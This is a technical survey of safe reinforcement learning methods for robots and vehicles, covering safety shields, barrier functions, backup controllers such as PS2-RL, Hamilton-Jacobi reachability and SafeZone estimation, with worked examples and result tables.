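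One remedy is to train separate networks for safety and reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023), a safety policy defines the safe region, and a task policy seeks reward inside it and copies the safety policy outside it. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that pursuing both aims in one policy can produce conflicting updates. It trains the task policy on reward alone, and a second network, the shield, changes each proposed action as little as possible to keep it within a learned safety limit. If the shield were perfect, the best task policy would earn the same return as the best safe policy in the original problem.

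Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom, a much larger system than those in the four control tasks above. While walking near a protected area, the robot reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the return it earned without the shield. But the shield depends on a learned estimate, and they say it is not a formal certificate.

Hao and colleagues keep one policy network and change how it learns. Their cone-constrained method first extends the constraint decay function to account for the severity of violations. Each state x has an unsafety score s(x) between 0 and 1, and the function satisfies F(x) = s(x) + γ(1 − s(x)) E[F(x′)], where E averages over the policy's possible actions. If s can only be 0 or 1 and the policy is deterministic, this reduces to the original function. A graded score gives the training algorithm more information because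 a slight violation counts for less than a severe one.

The method then compares two directions for adjusting the network's weights, one that raises return and one that lowers the average of F over the starting states. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other and combines what is left. Suppose a network had only two weights, with a return direction of (10, 0) and a safety direction of (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum, (9.4, 0.8), points against the safety direction and so increases risk. The corrected direction, roughly (0.58, 1.16), improves both return and safety.

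Hao and colleagues prove that, when the directions conflict, such a step increases return and reduces average risk, provided that the gradients are exact, the objectives are smooth and the step is small enough. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate its gradients from sampled runs. The guarantee also differs from that of feasible policy iteration, because average risk can fall even if the feasible region loses some states, as long as the gains elsewhere are larger.

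Their experiments include feasible region iteration, an earlier method that also uses the constraint decay function to expand the region. The table shows the violation rate and return on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, averaged over five training runs.

| | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone-constrained method | 4.9% / 23.7 | 0.5% / 28.6 | 0.3% / 25.1 | 4.5% / 13.9 |
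| Feasible region iteration | 4.8% / 18.1 | 6.6% / 30.7 | 8.3% / 10.1 | 83.6% / 25.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.5% / 19.3 | 48.5% / 25.8 | 3.3% / 21.9 | 17.6% / 3.3 |

Feasible region iteration had a violation rate of 83.6% on RacecarGoal, so a method designed to expand the safe region can still fail badly when it uses neural networks instead of a tabular representation. Hao and colleagues did not test FPI-SAC itself, which might have done better. Taken literally, the region-before-reward rule would exclude every policy in the table. A practical version would need some tolerance, for example by choosing the policy with the fewest violations and using return to break near ties. On CarGoal, that favours the cone-constrained method, which has about 7% less return than feasible region iteration but far fewer violations.

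### Random dynamics and starts outside the region

The rule can fail to distinguish between policies when the dynamics are random. Suppose that from any position there is a one-in-a-million chance that a gust of wind will blow a drone into a wall, whatever the policy does. No policy is then certain to be safe from any state, so X* is empty. Every policy passes the first part of the rule, and the second part has no states in which to compare returns. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a method for learning policies with larger feasible regions, assumes deterministic dynamics so that a single safe run proves that a start is feasible.

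Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the yes-or-no region with a probability. Their method, RESPO, estimates φ*(x), the chance that even a safest policy will ever reach a failure state from x. It then maximizes the average over starting states of

(1 − φ*(x)) V^π(x) − φ*(x) V_c^π(x),

where V_c^π is the discounted cost. If φ* is 0, only return counts, subject to the requirement that the cost be zero. If φ* is 1, only cost counts. In between, the objective mixes the two. At φ* = 0.2, for instance, return has a weight of 0.8 and cost a weight of 0.2. This brings back some of the trade-off that the original rule avoids. The algorithm also applies a Lagrange multiplier to the cost, and safety keeps its priority only if that multiplier can become large enough.

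RESPO also deals with starting states from which failure is unavoidable. A region-first rule does not rank policies there, so the outcome depends on what the algorithm minimizes. Suppose a robot must enter a hazard zone, either after 5 steps for one step at severity 3, or after 8 steps for 40 steps at severity 1. The constraint decay function favours the second option because failure comes later. Zhang and colleagues minimize the worst severity, which also favours the second. RESPO favours the first because it minimizes the discounted sum of severity, which is about 2.9 for the first option and 30.5 for the second.

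Minimizing the sum also gives the robot a reason to return to safety. Under a method that minimizes only the worst severity, a robot that has reached the deepest part of a hazard zone may stay there without further penalty. Ganai and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic system where return is possible, their best policy does return if the discount factor is close enough to 1. As later violations receive more weight, the total penalty for never returning grows until it exceeds the limited penalty for returning.

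The convergence proof for the full algorithm guarantees only a locally optimal policy, meaning one that small changes cannot improve. It assumes that the system is finite and that the different parts of the algorithm learn at suitable speeds. In the experiments, making the estimate of φ* learn faster or slower than intended led to overly cautious policies with low returns.

Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on six tasks from three simulators. It generally had the highest return among the safety methods, with few or no violations. On a button-pressing task, an earlier region-based method got slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. They also trained PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero, which is a simple way to require complete safety. It had few violations but got almost no reward.

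## Enlarging the region from which a backup controller can recover

Under the region-before-reward rule, designers seek the largest feasible region, but with neural networks nobody can be sure where that region ends. A more cautious approach starts from a small region that an engineer can prove safe and enlarges it while keeping it provably safe. The task policy can then pursue reward as long as a backup policy could still return the system to the provably safe region. Designers using this approach prefer the backup policy that can recover from the most states.

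### The level-set test

An earlier form of the idea comes from stability theory. A region of attraction is a set of states that the system never leaves under a given policy and from which it eventually settles at a goal state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. This is a stronger requirement than avoiding failure, since a car that circles forever without hitting anything is safe but never settles.

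The usual proof relies on a Lyapunov function W, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, its energy is often a good choice. A level set contains all states with W(x) ≤ c for some number c. Suppose that one step of the policy lowers W from every state in the level set except the goal:

W(f(x, π(x))) < W(x).

The system then stays in the level set, because W would have to rise for it to leave, and eventually reaches the goal. The test checks a condition on one step instead of infinitely many.

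In an invented example, x is the distance from the goal, W is x², and the policy moves the system from x to 0.5x + 0.5x³. The system moves from 0.8 to 0.66, which lowers W, but from 1.2 to 1.46, which raises it. The test succeeds for every level set with c below 1.

A computer can only test a finite grid of states, so the test requires a larger drop in W at each grid point to cover the states in between. If no state is more than τ from a grid point and the change in W varies by at most L per unit of distance, a drop of more than Lτ at every grid point is enough. In the example, with L = 2 and grid points 0.02 apart, the drop must exceed 0.02. Grid points up to 0.98 pass, except those within about 0.16 of the goal, where W is already small and drops by too little. The method therefore needs a small region around the goal that the designer already knows to be safe.

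*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) chooses the policy that passes the test on the largest level set. Because the dynamics may be partly unknown, the method models them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error bar to each prediction, and requires W to fall even in the worst case within the error bars. Measurements taken inside the current region shrink the error bars, which lets the region grow.

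Their exact selection problem is too hard to solve, so the practical algorithm trains a policy to keep cost low, with a penalty for failing the test, then measures the level set it achieves. If the set has shrunk, the designer can go back to the previous policy. In a simulation, the algorithm balanced a pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover beyond a certain angle. The initial model had the wrong mass and no friction, and the first policy was stable only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the true region, and the pendulum never fell. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues used narrower error bars than their theorem requires, which hold with high probability at each state separately but not necessarily at all states at once.

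The size of a certified region also depends on the choice of W. A quadratic W has elliptical level sets, and if a policy's true region were a parallelogram, the largest ellipse inside it would cover 79% of its area. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) keep the policy fixed and train a neural network as W, so that its level set takes the shape of the true region. They simulate the policy from states just outside the current level set. If a state ends up inside after some number of steps, they treat it as safe and retrain W to include it. They then repeat the one-step test before trusting the new set.

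On a pendulum, the network's level set covered most of the true region after 18 updates. A quadratic W and a polynomial W both certified less. The polynomial did badly because it could not represent the limit on the motor's torque. The policy was the same in all three cases, so ranking policies by certified region can favour one with a better proof over one that is safe from more states. The certified set may also shrink between updates.

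### Barrier functions

A region of attraction ties the system to one policy and one goal. A control barrier function is less restrictive, because it allows any action that keeps the system inside a chosen set. The sign convention is the reverse of the one for constraints above, so h(x) ≥ 0 now marks the safe side. A function h is a control barrier function if, in every state of the set, at least one available action satisfies

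dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge of the set, but it must slow its approach as h gets smaller, and at the edge h may not fall at all.

For the car that can brake at 5 m/s², a suitable function is h = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. This is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Using d alone as h fails because when d is zero and the car is still moving, no amount of braking stops d from falling at that instant. If the car brakes at rate b, h changes at the rate −v + vb/5, so full braking keeps it constant. With α(h) equal to h per second, the condition becomes b ≥ 5(1 − h/v). At 10 m/s, the car need not brake 20 metres from the wall, must brake at 1 m/s² or more at 18 metres, and must brake fully at 10 metres.

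A safety filter uses this condition to correct the task policy's actions. If the policy proposes no braking at 18 metres, the filter changes the action to braking at 1 m/s², the closest action that satisfies the condition.

Finding h is the hard part. The car's formula comes from its stopping distance, but most robots have no such formula, and methods that construct a barrier function often produce a very small safe set. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) and *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) both note that a small set limits how well the filtered controller can perform.

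### Recovering to a small base set

Backup control barrier functions avoid the search for a large set. The designer needs three things:

- a small base set B, together with a controller that provably keeps the system inside it;
- a backup policy π_b, which tries to steer the system into B from outside;
- a time limit T for doing so.

The recoverable set C_T(π_b) contains every state from which the backup policy π_b, run for T seconds, would avoid all failure states and end with the system in B. A computer can check whether a state belongs to the set by simulating π_b from that state for T seconds, so the set doesn't have to be described with a formula.

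The recoverable set C_T is safe because the backup policy can always bring the system to B, where the base controller keeps it. If the backup policy runs for one second from a state in C_T, the rest of the simulated path still leads to B, so the new state is also in C_T. A longer time limit T can only add states, and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that with T = 0 the recoverable set is just the base set.

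In the braking car example, the size of the recoverable set depends on both the time limit and the backup policy. The base set consists of all states in which the car stands still in front of the wall, and the backup is policy A, which brakes at 5 m/s². With a limit of 1 second, A can stop the car only from 5 m/s or less, and its recoverable set covers 47.9% of the rectangle of starting states. With 2 seconds, the set covers 83.3%, which is A's whole feasible region. Policy B, which brakes half as hard, covers 45.8% with a limit of 2 seconds and needs 4 seconds to reach its maximum of 66.7%.

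A long limit adds computation, because the filter must check every moment of a longer simulation each time it chooses an action. Researchers have proposed other ways to enlarge the set. The sum-of-squares method searches for a larger base set with a matching controller. *SafeSpace* (2026) combines the sets of several backup barrier functions. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) reuses segments of backup trajectories to enlarge the target that a new recovery has to reach.

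### Training the backup policy

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, keep the base set and the time limit fixed and train a better backup policy. Their method, PS2-RL, first trains the backup policy and then trains the policy that does the task.

The base set is a small ellipsoid around an equilibrium, such as a drone hovering in place. Close to an equilibrium the system behaves almost linearly, so a standard linear controller with a quadratic Lyapunov function passes the level-set test. The designer shrinks the ellipsoid until all its states are allowed and the controller never needs more force than the motors can produce. The base set is the only region that requires this kind of explicit proof.

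Outside the base set, a neural network acts as the backup policy. The aim of the first phase is to maximize

μ(C_T(π_b) ∩ (Ω \ B)),

where Ω is a design region chosen by the engineer, Ω \ B is the part of it outside the base set, and μ is a way of measuring size, such as area or the share of a list of test states. The criterion is thus the coverage of the recoverable set, with Ω and μ defining the reference set.

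This quantity is awkward to train on directly, so Yun and colleagues train on a safe-arrival value instead. If the backup policy first reaches the base set after N steps without a failure, the starting state has the value βᴺ, where β is a discount factor below one. If it fails first or never arrives, the value is 0. The value also follows a one-step rule:

- in the base set, it is 1;
- in a failure state, it is 0;
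- anywhere else, it is β times the value of the next state.

It works like the constraint decay function in reverse, since a high value means a quick recovery. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train the backup policy because of the one-step rule.

The safe-arrival value and the size of the recoverable set can rank backup policies differently. In the lane-keeping experiment, β is 0.92 and the time limit of 1 second allows 20 steps. Suppose one backup policy arrives from two starting states in 5 and 25 steps, and another arrives in 19 and 20. The first policy's values add up to 0.78 and the second's to 0.39, but only the second policy recovers from both states in time. A policy that arrives as early as possible from every state is best by both measures, because it has the highest value everywhere and meets any time limit that some policy could meet. A trained network only approximates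 that policy, so the size of the recoverable set still needs to be measured separately.

Training begins with easy starting states. In the lane-keeping task, the algorithm first draws states close to the base set, then widens the range slightly whenever more than 90% of the last 50 attempts succeed.

### Keeping the task policy's actions recoverable

The second phase freezes the backup policy and attaches a projection layer to the task policy. At every control step, the layer works as follows:

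1. It simulates the backup policy for T seconds from the current state.
2. It calculates how a small change in the current state would shift that simulated path.
3. It uses this to write conditions on the current action, which limit how fast the path may approach a failure state and how fast its end point may approach the edge of the base set.
4. It picks the allowed action closest to the one the task policy proposed.

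For these systems, each condition is a linear inequality in the action, so step 4 is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. A solution always exists when the state is inside the recoverable set, because the backup policy's action satisfies every condition. The lane-keeping task has 89 inequalities, and the whole procedure takes about 0.34 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

Because the layer is differentiable, the training algorithm can account for the correction when it adjusts the network, so the task policy learns which proposals lead to good results after projection. Yun and colleagues prove that the projected policy is safe from every start in the recoverable set, however badly the task policy has learned. The backup network needs no certificate, because the layer simulates what it would do each time. A poor backup network makes the recoverable set small, but the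 guarantee still holds within that set.

The proof relies on frequent checks because the layer tests the simulated path only at sampled moments. *SafeSpace* notes that such sampling admits some states that a continuous check would reject. The guarantee holds between samples only if the system changes smoothly and the controller acts fast enough.

### Lane keeping

In the first experiment, a simplified vehicle called a unicycle must follow a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side of the lane's centre, at 5 m/s for 20 seconds. It must never go more than 1.8 metres from the centre or turn more than 60° away from the lane's direction. The path is designed to exceed the 1.8-metre limit, so no safe policy can follow it exactly. Even a vehicle that followed the path perfectly within that limit, and stayed at the limit whenever the path went beyond it, would have a root-mean-square error of about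 0.35 metres.

Yun and colleagues compared a learned backup policy with an analytic one, the same linear controller that works in the base set. They tested recovery within 1 second from about 4.9 million grid points, covering every allowed position and heading at speeds from 0 to 12 m/s. The learned backup recovered from 33% of the points, compared with 23% for the analytic one. These included 99.08% of the points from which the analytic backup could recover. The learned backup's region therefore does not quite contain the analytic one's, and it ranks higher because it covers more points.

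They then trained task policies with each backup and with several other methods, using ten random seeds for each, and tested every trained policy for 1,000 episodes. The errors in the table are typical root-mean-square values across seeds.

| | Lateral error | Speed error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 0.80 m/s | 100% |
| PS2-RL, analytic backup | 0.97 m | 0.43 m/s | 100% |
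| High penalty | 1.11 m | 1.85 m/s | 100% |
| Fixed barrier function | 1.75 m | 3.71 m/s | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 0.48 m/s | 97.8% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 1.22 m/s | 30.0% |

The learned backup, which has a larger recoverable set, cut the lateral error almost by half but nearly doubled the speed error. This is a clear gain under the task's reward, which weights each squared metre of lateral error about 19 times as heavily as each unit of squared speed error. But the analytic backup might be the better choice for a delivery vehicle that must keep to a schedule.

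The high-penalty policy is ordinary soft actor-critic with 1,000 subtracted from the reward for each unsafe step. It has no projection layer and no proof of safety, but like PS2-RL, it was safe in all 10,000 test episodes. Its lateral error of 1.11 metres is twice that of PS2-RL with the learned backup, but not much worse than the 0.97 metres with the analytic backup. In this task, the proof alone improved tracking only modestly. In the second experiment, the same penalty method violated the constraint in about 0.1% of episodes.

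Model predictive shielding also simulates a recovery policy, but it switches between that policy and the task policy instead of making the smallest correction. Yun and colleagues attribute its occasional failures to rapid switching near the edge of the lane.

### A quadrotor under a ceiling

The second experiment uses a simulated quadrotor whose state consists of ten numbers describing its position, velocity and orientation. The task is to fly a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 metres while flipping through 360°. The top of the loop is at 3.5 metres, but the quadrotor must stay below a ceiling at 3 metres.

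A grid over ten dimensions is infeasible, so Yun and colleagues built the design region from the task. They recorded the states that an ordinary tracking policy visited on the loop, altered them slightly, and tested whether the backup controller could recover from the altered states within 2 seconds. They also added artificial states below the forbidden top of the loop.

| Starting states | Number | Analytic backup | Learned backup |
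|---|---|---|---|
| On the flight path, away from the ceiling | 1,024 | 77.7% | 96.1% |
| Less than 0.25 m below the ceiling | 1,024 | 35.5% | 69.3% |
| Below the top of the loop | 1,024 | 47.3% | 78.6% |
| All, including 512 close to the base set | 3,584 | 60% | 84% |

The learned backup is better in every group, so it is also better overall, however many states the designer drew from each group. Those numbers do affect the size of the gap between the two policies.

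The typical position error fell from 1.34 metres with the analytic backup to 0.59 metres with the learned one, and the errors in velocity and orientation fell by roughly half. Both versions were safe in every episode. When Yun and colleagues added a wall on each side and trained a new backup, the position error was 0.74 metres and there were again no failures. The number of inequalities nearly tripled to 312, but the time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds.

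### Measuring against the largest possible region

A rise from 0.23 to 0.33 means that one backup is better than another, but it doesn't measure how much room for improvement is left. Measuring that requires comparing the recoverable set with the maximum feasible region, which Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute for small systems. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes reachability as a game between two players. One controls the system and tries to avoid failure, and the other controls disturbances such as wind and tries to cause it. In the paper's example, one player flies an aircraft that must stay at least five miles from another, and the second player flies the other aircraft to make this as hard as possible.

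The method turns the yes-or-no outcome of the game into a number. Let g(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure state, with a negative sign for states that have already failed. The value V(x) is the smallest g along the path when both players play as well as they can. In discrete time, a computer finds it by starting from V = g and repeating the update

V(x) ← min{ g(x), max over actions a, min over disturbances w, of V(f(x, a, w)) }.

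When V stops changing, failure is unavoidable in the worst case from any state where V is below zero. The remaining states form the maximum feasible region, and a policy that takes the best action in each state stays inside it. For the braking car, V is d − v²/10, the same as its barrier function. At 10 m/s and 8 metres from the wall, V is −2, so the car cannot avoid hitting the wall.

The method fails for large systems because the computer stores V on a grid. With 100 points along each dimension, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 grid points, a six-dimensional one needs a trillion, and the ten-dimensional quadrotor needs 10²⁰. At four bytes per point, the quadrotor's grid would take up 400 million terabytes. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit at fewer than six dimensions in most cases. Some larger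 systems, such as a simplified ten-dimensional quadrotor that Bansal and colleagues cite, split into smaller parts that a computer can solve separately, but many do not.

Yun and colleagues could compare the learned recoverable set with a Hamilton-Jacobi computation on the unicycle because it has only three dimensions. The learned set covered 98.18% of the grid points that the computation found safe. This was a separate test with a newly trained backup policy and a time limit of 3 seconds instead of 1. It used only one slice of the state space, with the speed fixed at 5 m/s, the speed at the centre of the base set. The backup in the tracking experiment therefore may not have covered 98% of the possible region.

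Its shorter limit rules out many safe states. The base set contains only speeds within about 0.34 m/s of 5 m/s, and the vehicle can change its speed by at most 5 m/s in a second. A vehicle going straight down the middle of the lane at 11 m/s is safe, but no backup policy could return it to the base set in 1 second. Such states count against every backup, so the figure of 0.33 partly reflects the choice of base set and time limit.

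For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate V. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) does so on problems with up to 80 dimensions. However, a network may mark unsafe states as safe, and the share of safe states it identifies does not reveal this error. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) compares learned safe sets for a ten-dimensional quadrotor among obstacles. In one illustrated scene, two rival methods marked almost every safe state as safe, but also some states from which their own policies crashed. Across all settings, the first rival's policy collided in 0.05% to 0.60% of runs, the second's in 0.10% to 13.2%, and that of the paper's own method in at most 0.16%. The safe set learned by the paper's method covered 99.5% of a reference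 safe set among sparse obstacles, but only 79% among dense ones.

*Contract2Reach* (2026) therefore reports both the overlap between the claimed and true sets and the share of claimed states from which the controller fails. It warns that the two measures together can still miss errors at the edge of the set, where there are few test states but the controller has to act correctly. PS2-RL avoids falsely claiming that states are recoverable as long as its simulation is accurate, because it counts a state as recoverable only if a simulated recovery succeeds.

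### Does a larger region lead to a better task policy?

Yun and colleagues enlarge the recoverable set because a small one tightly restricts the task policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this in the ideal case, proving that a filter that blocks every unsafe action and otherwise restricts the policy as little as possible does not reduce long-run performance.

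The theory is less useful for comparing two filters that both fall short of the ideal. At best, PS2-RL finds the highest return among the policies that its backup can certify, and enlarging the recoverable set does not always enlarge that group. The actions the layer allows in a state depend on whether the simulated recovery succeeds and on how much safety margin it keeps along the way. A fast backup policy that cuts close to the edge of the lane may recover from more states than a gentler one, yet allow fewer actions in some of them.

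The experimental support comes mainly from two matched comparisons, each between one learned and one analytic backup. On the unicycle, lateral error was 45% lower with the backup whose recoverable set was 43% larger. On the quadrotor, position error was 56% lower with the backup whose set was 40% larger. With ten seeds, random variation in training the task policy is unlikely to explain these differences. But comparing only two backups per task cannot show whether performance rises steadily with the size of the set, levels off, or depends on which states the larger set adds. A stronger test would train task policies with a series of backups that have increasingly large recoverable sets, including some that add only states the task never visits.

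Both tasks also favour the criterion. Each reference path leaves the allowed states, so the best policy spends much of its time at the edge of the recoverable set, where extra room is most useful. A vehicle that only had to stay near the middle of the lane would probably gain little from a larger set. In the quadrotor task, the designer measured recovery at the states that the task visits, so the result supports enlarging the recoverable set along the intended path but does not show that larger sets are better in general.

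Another experiment suggests that training with the projection layer matters about as much as the region. Yun and colleagues compared the best quadrotor policy, which was trained with the layer, with an ordinary tracking policy that got the same layer only after training. Both used the same backup, so they had the same recoverable set, and both were safe in all 1,000 episodes. The errors of the policy trained with the layer were 41% to 45% lower. When the researchers removed the layer from that policy, the quadrotor hit the ceiling in every episode, overshooting by 0.49 metres on average. The task network had learned to rely on the layer for safety, so an engineer who chooses this policy must keep the layer and the backup running with it.

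All of these results assume that the designer knows the system's equations and that nothing random happens. Berkenkamp and colleagues allowed for errors in the model, but PS2-RL does not, and Yun and colleagues have not yet tested it on hardware. In the braking car example, suppose the simulated car brakes at 5 m/s² but the real one manages only 4 m/s². At 10 m/s and 11 metres from the wall, the car counts as recoverable, but it needs 12.5 metres to stop. A larger recoverable set lets the task policy come closer to the true limit, which leaves less room for such an error. An engineer who doubts the model could simulate the recovery with weaker brakes than the real car is expected to have, and accept a smaller recoverable region.

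## Preferring a small region that the policy rarely leaves

A backup policy that can recover from more states gives the task policy more freedom to act, but it also gives engineers more states to inspect. *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies* (Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz, 2022) presents a method for finding a small set of states, called a SafeZone, that a given policy rarely leaves. The method needs only recordings of the policy's runs, not a model of the environment.

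### Escape probability

A run escapes a set F of states if it visits any state outside F. The escape probability Δ(F) is the chance that a random run escapes F. A good SafeZone has a low escape probability and few states. No run escapes the set of all states, but using that set saves no work. The designer therefore picks a limit ρ and looks for the smallest set with Δ(F) ≤ ρ. The size of that set is k*(ρ), or k* for short.

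In an invented example, a delivery robot starts every run at a dock. It goes to the packing area in 70% of runs, up a ramp to the yard in 12%, and through a hall to one of six equally likely offices in 18%. There are 11 places in total, including the dock, ramp and hall.

| Zone | Places | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dock, packing area | 2 | 30% |
| Dock, packing area, hall, ramp | 4 | 30% |
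| Dock, packing area, ramp, yard | 4 | 18% |
| Dock, packing area, ramp, yard, hall, three offices | 8 | 9% |
| Everything | 11 | 0% |

With a limit of 20%, the best zone has four places. Halving the limit to 10% doubles the zone to eight places, because adding each rarely used office removes only 3 percentage points.

The name "SafeZone" is misleading because the definition does not mention failure states. A robot that hits the same shelf in every run could have a tiny SafeZone with an escape probability of zero. A small zone is therefore a reason to prefer a policy only if engineers separately check that the policy is safe inside it.

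### What a small zone saves

Cohen and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that assembles products. If its zone is small, the manufacturer can test every state in it on a limited budget. The arm alerts an operator whenever a run leaves the zone, and a low escape probability keeps these alerts rare. They also suggest using SafeZones to decide where to put roadside sensors for autonomous cars. A car needs sensors along its whole route, which is why a single state outside the zone counts as an escape.

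A small zone also reduces the work of a safety proof. If engineers prove that the policy cannot fail while it stays in the zone, the policy's failure probability is at most Δ(F), even if it fails every time it leaves. But for the delivery robot, checking four places guarantees only that at most 18% of runs fail, which is far too weak if a failure could injure someone.

Researchers in formal verification had already used a similar idea. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019), in *Of Cores*, define a core as a set of states that the system leaves with probability below ε, whatever policy controls it. In one of their examples, cosmic radiation has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of causing a hazardous error in a flight computer. An analyst can assume that this error always leads to a crash and skip the many states of the recovery procedure, with almost no loss of accuracy. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024),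 in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, likewise obtain upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching a given state by exploring only the most relevant states.

A core has to work for every policy, so an engineer cannot use it to choose between policies. It may also be much larger than one policy's SafeZone. If the system can move between all its states indefinitely, the only core is the whole system, although Křetínský and Meggendorfer also define a version of the core for a limited number of steps.

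### Why the most visited states can be a poor choice

Choosing the states that the policy visits most often doesn't always produce the zone with the lowest escape probability. The delivery robot most often visits the dock, the packing area and the hall, with the ramp and the yard tied for fourth. A zone of the dock, packing area, hall and ramp has an escape probability of 30%, no better than the dock and packing area alone, because every run through the hall ends in an office outside the zone and every run up the ramp ends in the yard, which is also outside. Replacing the hall with the yard puts the whole ramp route inside the zone and lowers the escape probability to 18%.

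Visit counts are enough to solve an easier problem, minimizing the average number of visited states outside the zone. The zone with the hall is better by that measure, with 0.30 outside states visited per run against 0.36 for the zone with the yard. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a "lite" version of an office program. If a company kept only the most popular 90% of the program's states, it might leave out the state for saving a file.

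They analyse three simple methods and compare them with their own algorithm, Finding SafeZone. In the table, H is the number of steps in a run, and ε and δ are small tolerances that the designer chooses.

| Method | Limit on escape probability | Limit on size |
|---|---|---|
| Keep states that appear in at least a share ρ/k* of runs | 2ρ | k*H/ρ |
| Keep every state seen in a sample of runs | 2ρ | a constant times k*H ln k* |
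| Keep the likeliest states at each time step | ρH | k* |
| Finding SafeZone | 2ρ + 2ε | (2 + δ)k* |

With runs of 300 steps and ρ = 5%, the first method may return a zone 6,000 times larger than necessary. For the same values, the third method's upper limit on a probability is 15, which is useless because probabilities never exceed 1. Its guarantee also covers only systems in which no state can occur at two different times. Cohen and colleagues construct cases in which each simple method does about as badly as its limits allow.

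Finding the smallest zone exactly is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof uses one of these, the clique problem, which here asks whether a network where everyone has exactly d friends contains k people who are all friends with one another. One person sends a message to a random friend, who passes it to a random friend of their own. If the first person belongs to such a group, the message stays in the group for both steps with probability ((k − 1)/d)². For any other set of k people, the probability is lower. With d = 5 and k = 4, it is 36% for a group of mutual friends and at most 32% otherwise. A method that always finds the best zone would therefore also determine whether the group exists.

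### An algorithm within a factor of about two

Although finding the best zone is hard, measuring the escape probability of a given zone is easy. To get within one percentage point with 99% confidence, about 26,500 runs are enough, however many states the system has. Finding SafeZone uses such measurements to decide when to stop:

1. Start with a zone F that contains only the starting state.
2. Record a run and count the states it would add to F. Call this number n.
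3. If n is above zero, add the run's states to F with probability 1/n.
4. After each addition, estimate the escape probability from new runs. Stop if it is at most 2ρ + ε, and otherwise return to step 2.

Step 3 keeps the zone F small. A run with n new states is accepted with probability 1/n, so it adds one state on average, regardless of n. Let F* be a smallest zone with an escape probability of at most ρ, and let k* be its number of states. Until the algorithm stops, more than a fraction 2ρ of runs contain new states. At most a fraction ρ of runs leave F*, so at least half of the runs with new states stay inside F*. On average, F therefore gains at least as many states from F* as from outside it. Since F* has k* states, the expected size of F is at most 2k*.

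To get a guarantee that holds with 99% probability instead of on average, the designer repeats the algorithm about 34 times and keeps the smallest zone, whose size is then at most 7/3 of k*. The number of recorded runs grows polynomially with k*, the length of a run and the required precision, but does not depend on the total number of states.

For the delivery robot with ρ = 20%, the algorithm most likely adds the packing area first. The escape probability is then 30%, below the stopping threshold of 40%, so the algorithm returns two places. A designer who needs a 20% limit has to set ρ slightly below 10%. The size guarantee is then relative to the best zone for that stricter limit, which has eight places instead of four.

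This looseness also affects comparisons between policies. If the algorithm finds a zone of 100 states for one policy and 150 for another, the second policy might still have the smaller optimal zone. But if the aim is to reduce testing, the size of the zone that the engineers will actually test is what matters.

### Two policies on one grid

Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 30-by-30 grid. A robot starts in the middle of the left edge and has to reach the middle of the right edge. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot slips down one cell. Under the first policy, the robot goes right until it reaches the edge and then climbs to the goal.

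Finding SafeZone built zones from 2,000 runs of this policy and tested them on another 2,000. Its method did better than the simple methods, and 250 of the 900 cells were enough to contain over 80% of the test runs. With only 60 cells, the method that picks the most likely states at each step chose disconnected cells that contained no complete run, while Finding SafeZone's method chose cells that contained several.

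Under the second policy, the robot returns to the middle row after every slip before continuing right. All three algorithms found regions that contained over 85% of this policy's runs using only 14% of the cells, or about 126.

The second policy needs fewer cells because it corrects each slip at once, while slips add up under the first. The stated probabilities imply that the robot is about three rows too low on average when it reaches the right edge under the first policy. They also imply that a zone of the middle row and the two rows below it contains about 96% of the second policy's runs but only 36% of the first's.

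According to Cohen and colleagues, the second policy takes more steps to reach the goal. In the bottom row, where the robot cannot slip any lower, the first policy moves it right, while under the second it keeps climbing and slipping back. Cohen and colleagues do not report the size of the delay, but it should be negligible on this grid, because the bottom row is about 15 rows below the start and the robot almost never gets there. Both policies need about 36 steps on average. If the start and goal were only one row above the bottom, the first policy would need about 33 steps and the second still about 36. Whether a smaller zone slows the robot therefore depends on the environment.

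### States visited and states recoverable

A policy can satisfy both the preference for a small SafeZone and the earlier rules that favour a large feasible region. A SafeZone describes where a policy goes from its usual starts, while a feasible region describes where it could start, or end up after a push, and still avoid failure. In the braking example, if the car always starts at 4 m/s and 10 metres from the wall, policy A takes it through the same short sequence of states every time, so the policy's SafeZone is tiny. Its feasible region is still as large as any policy's can be.

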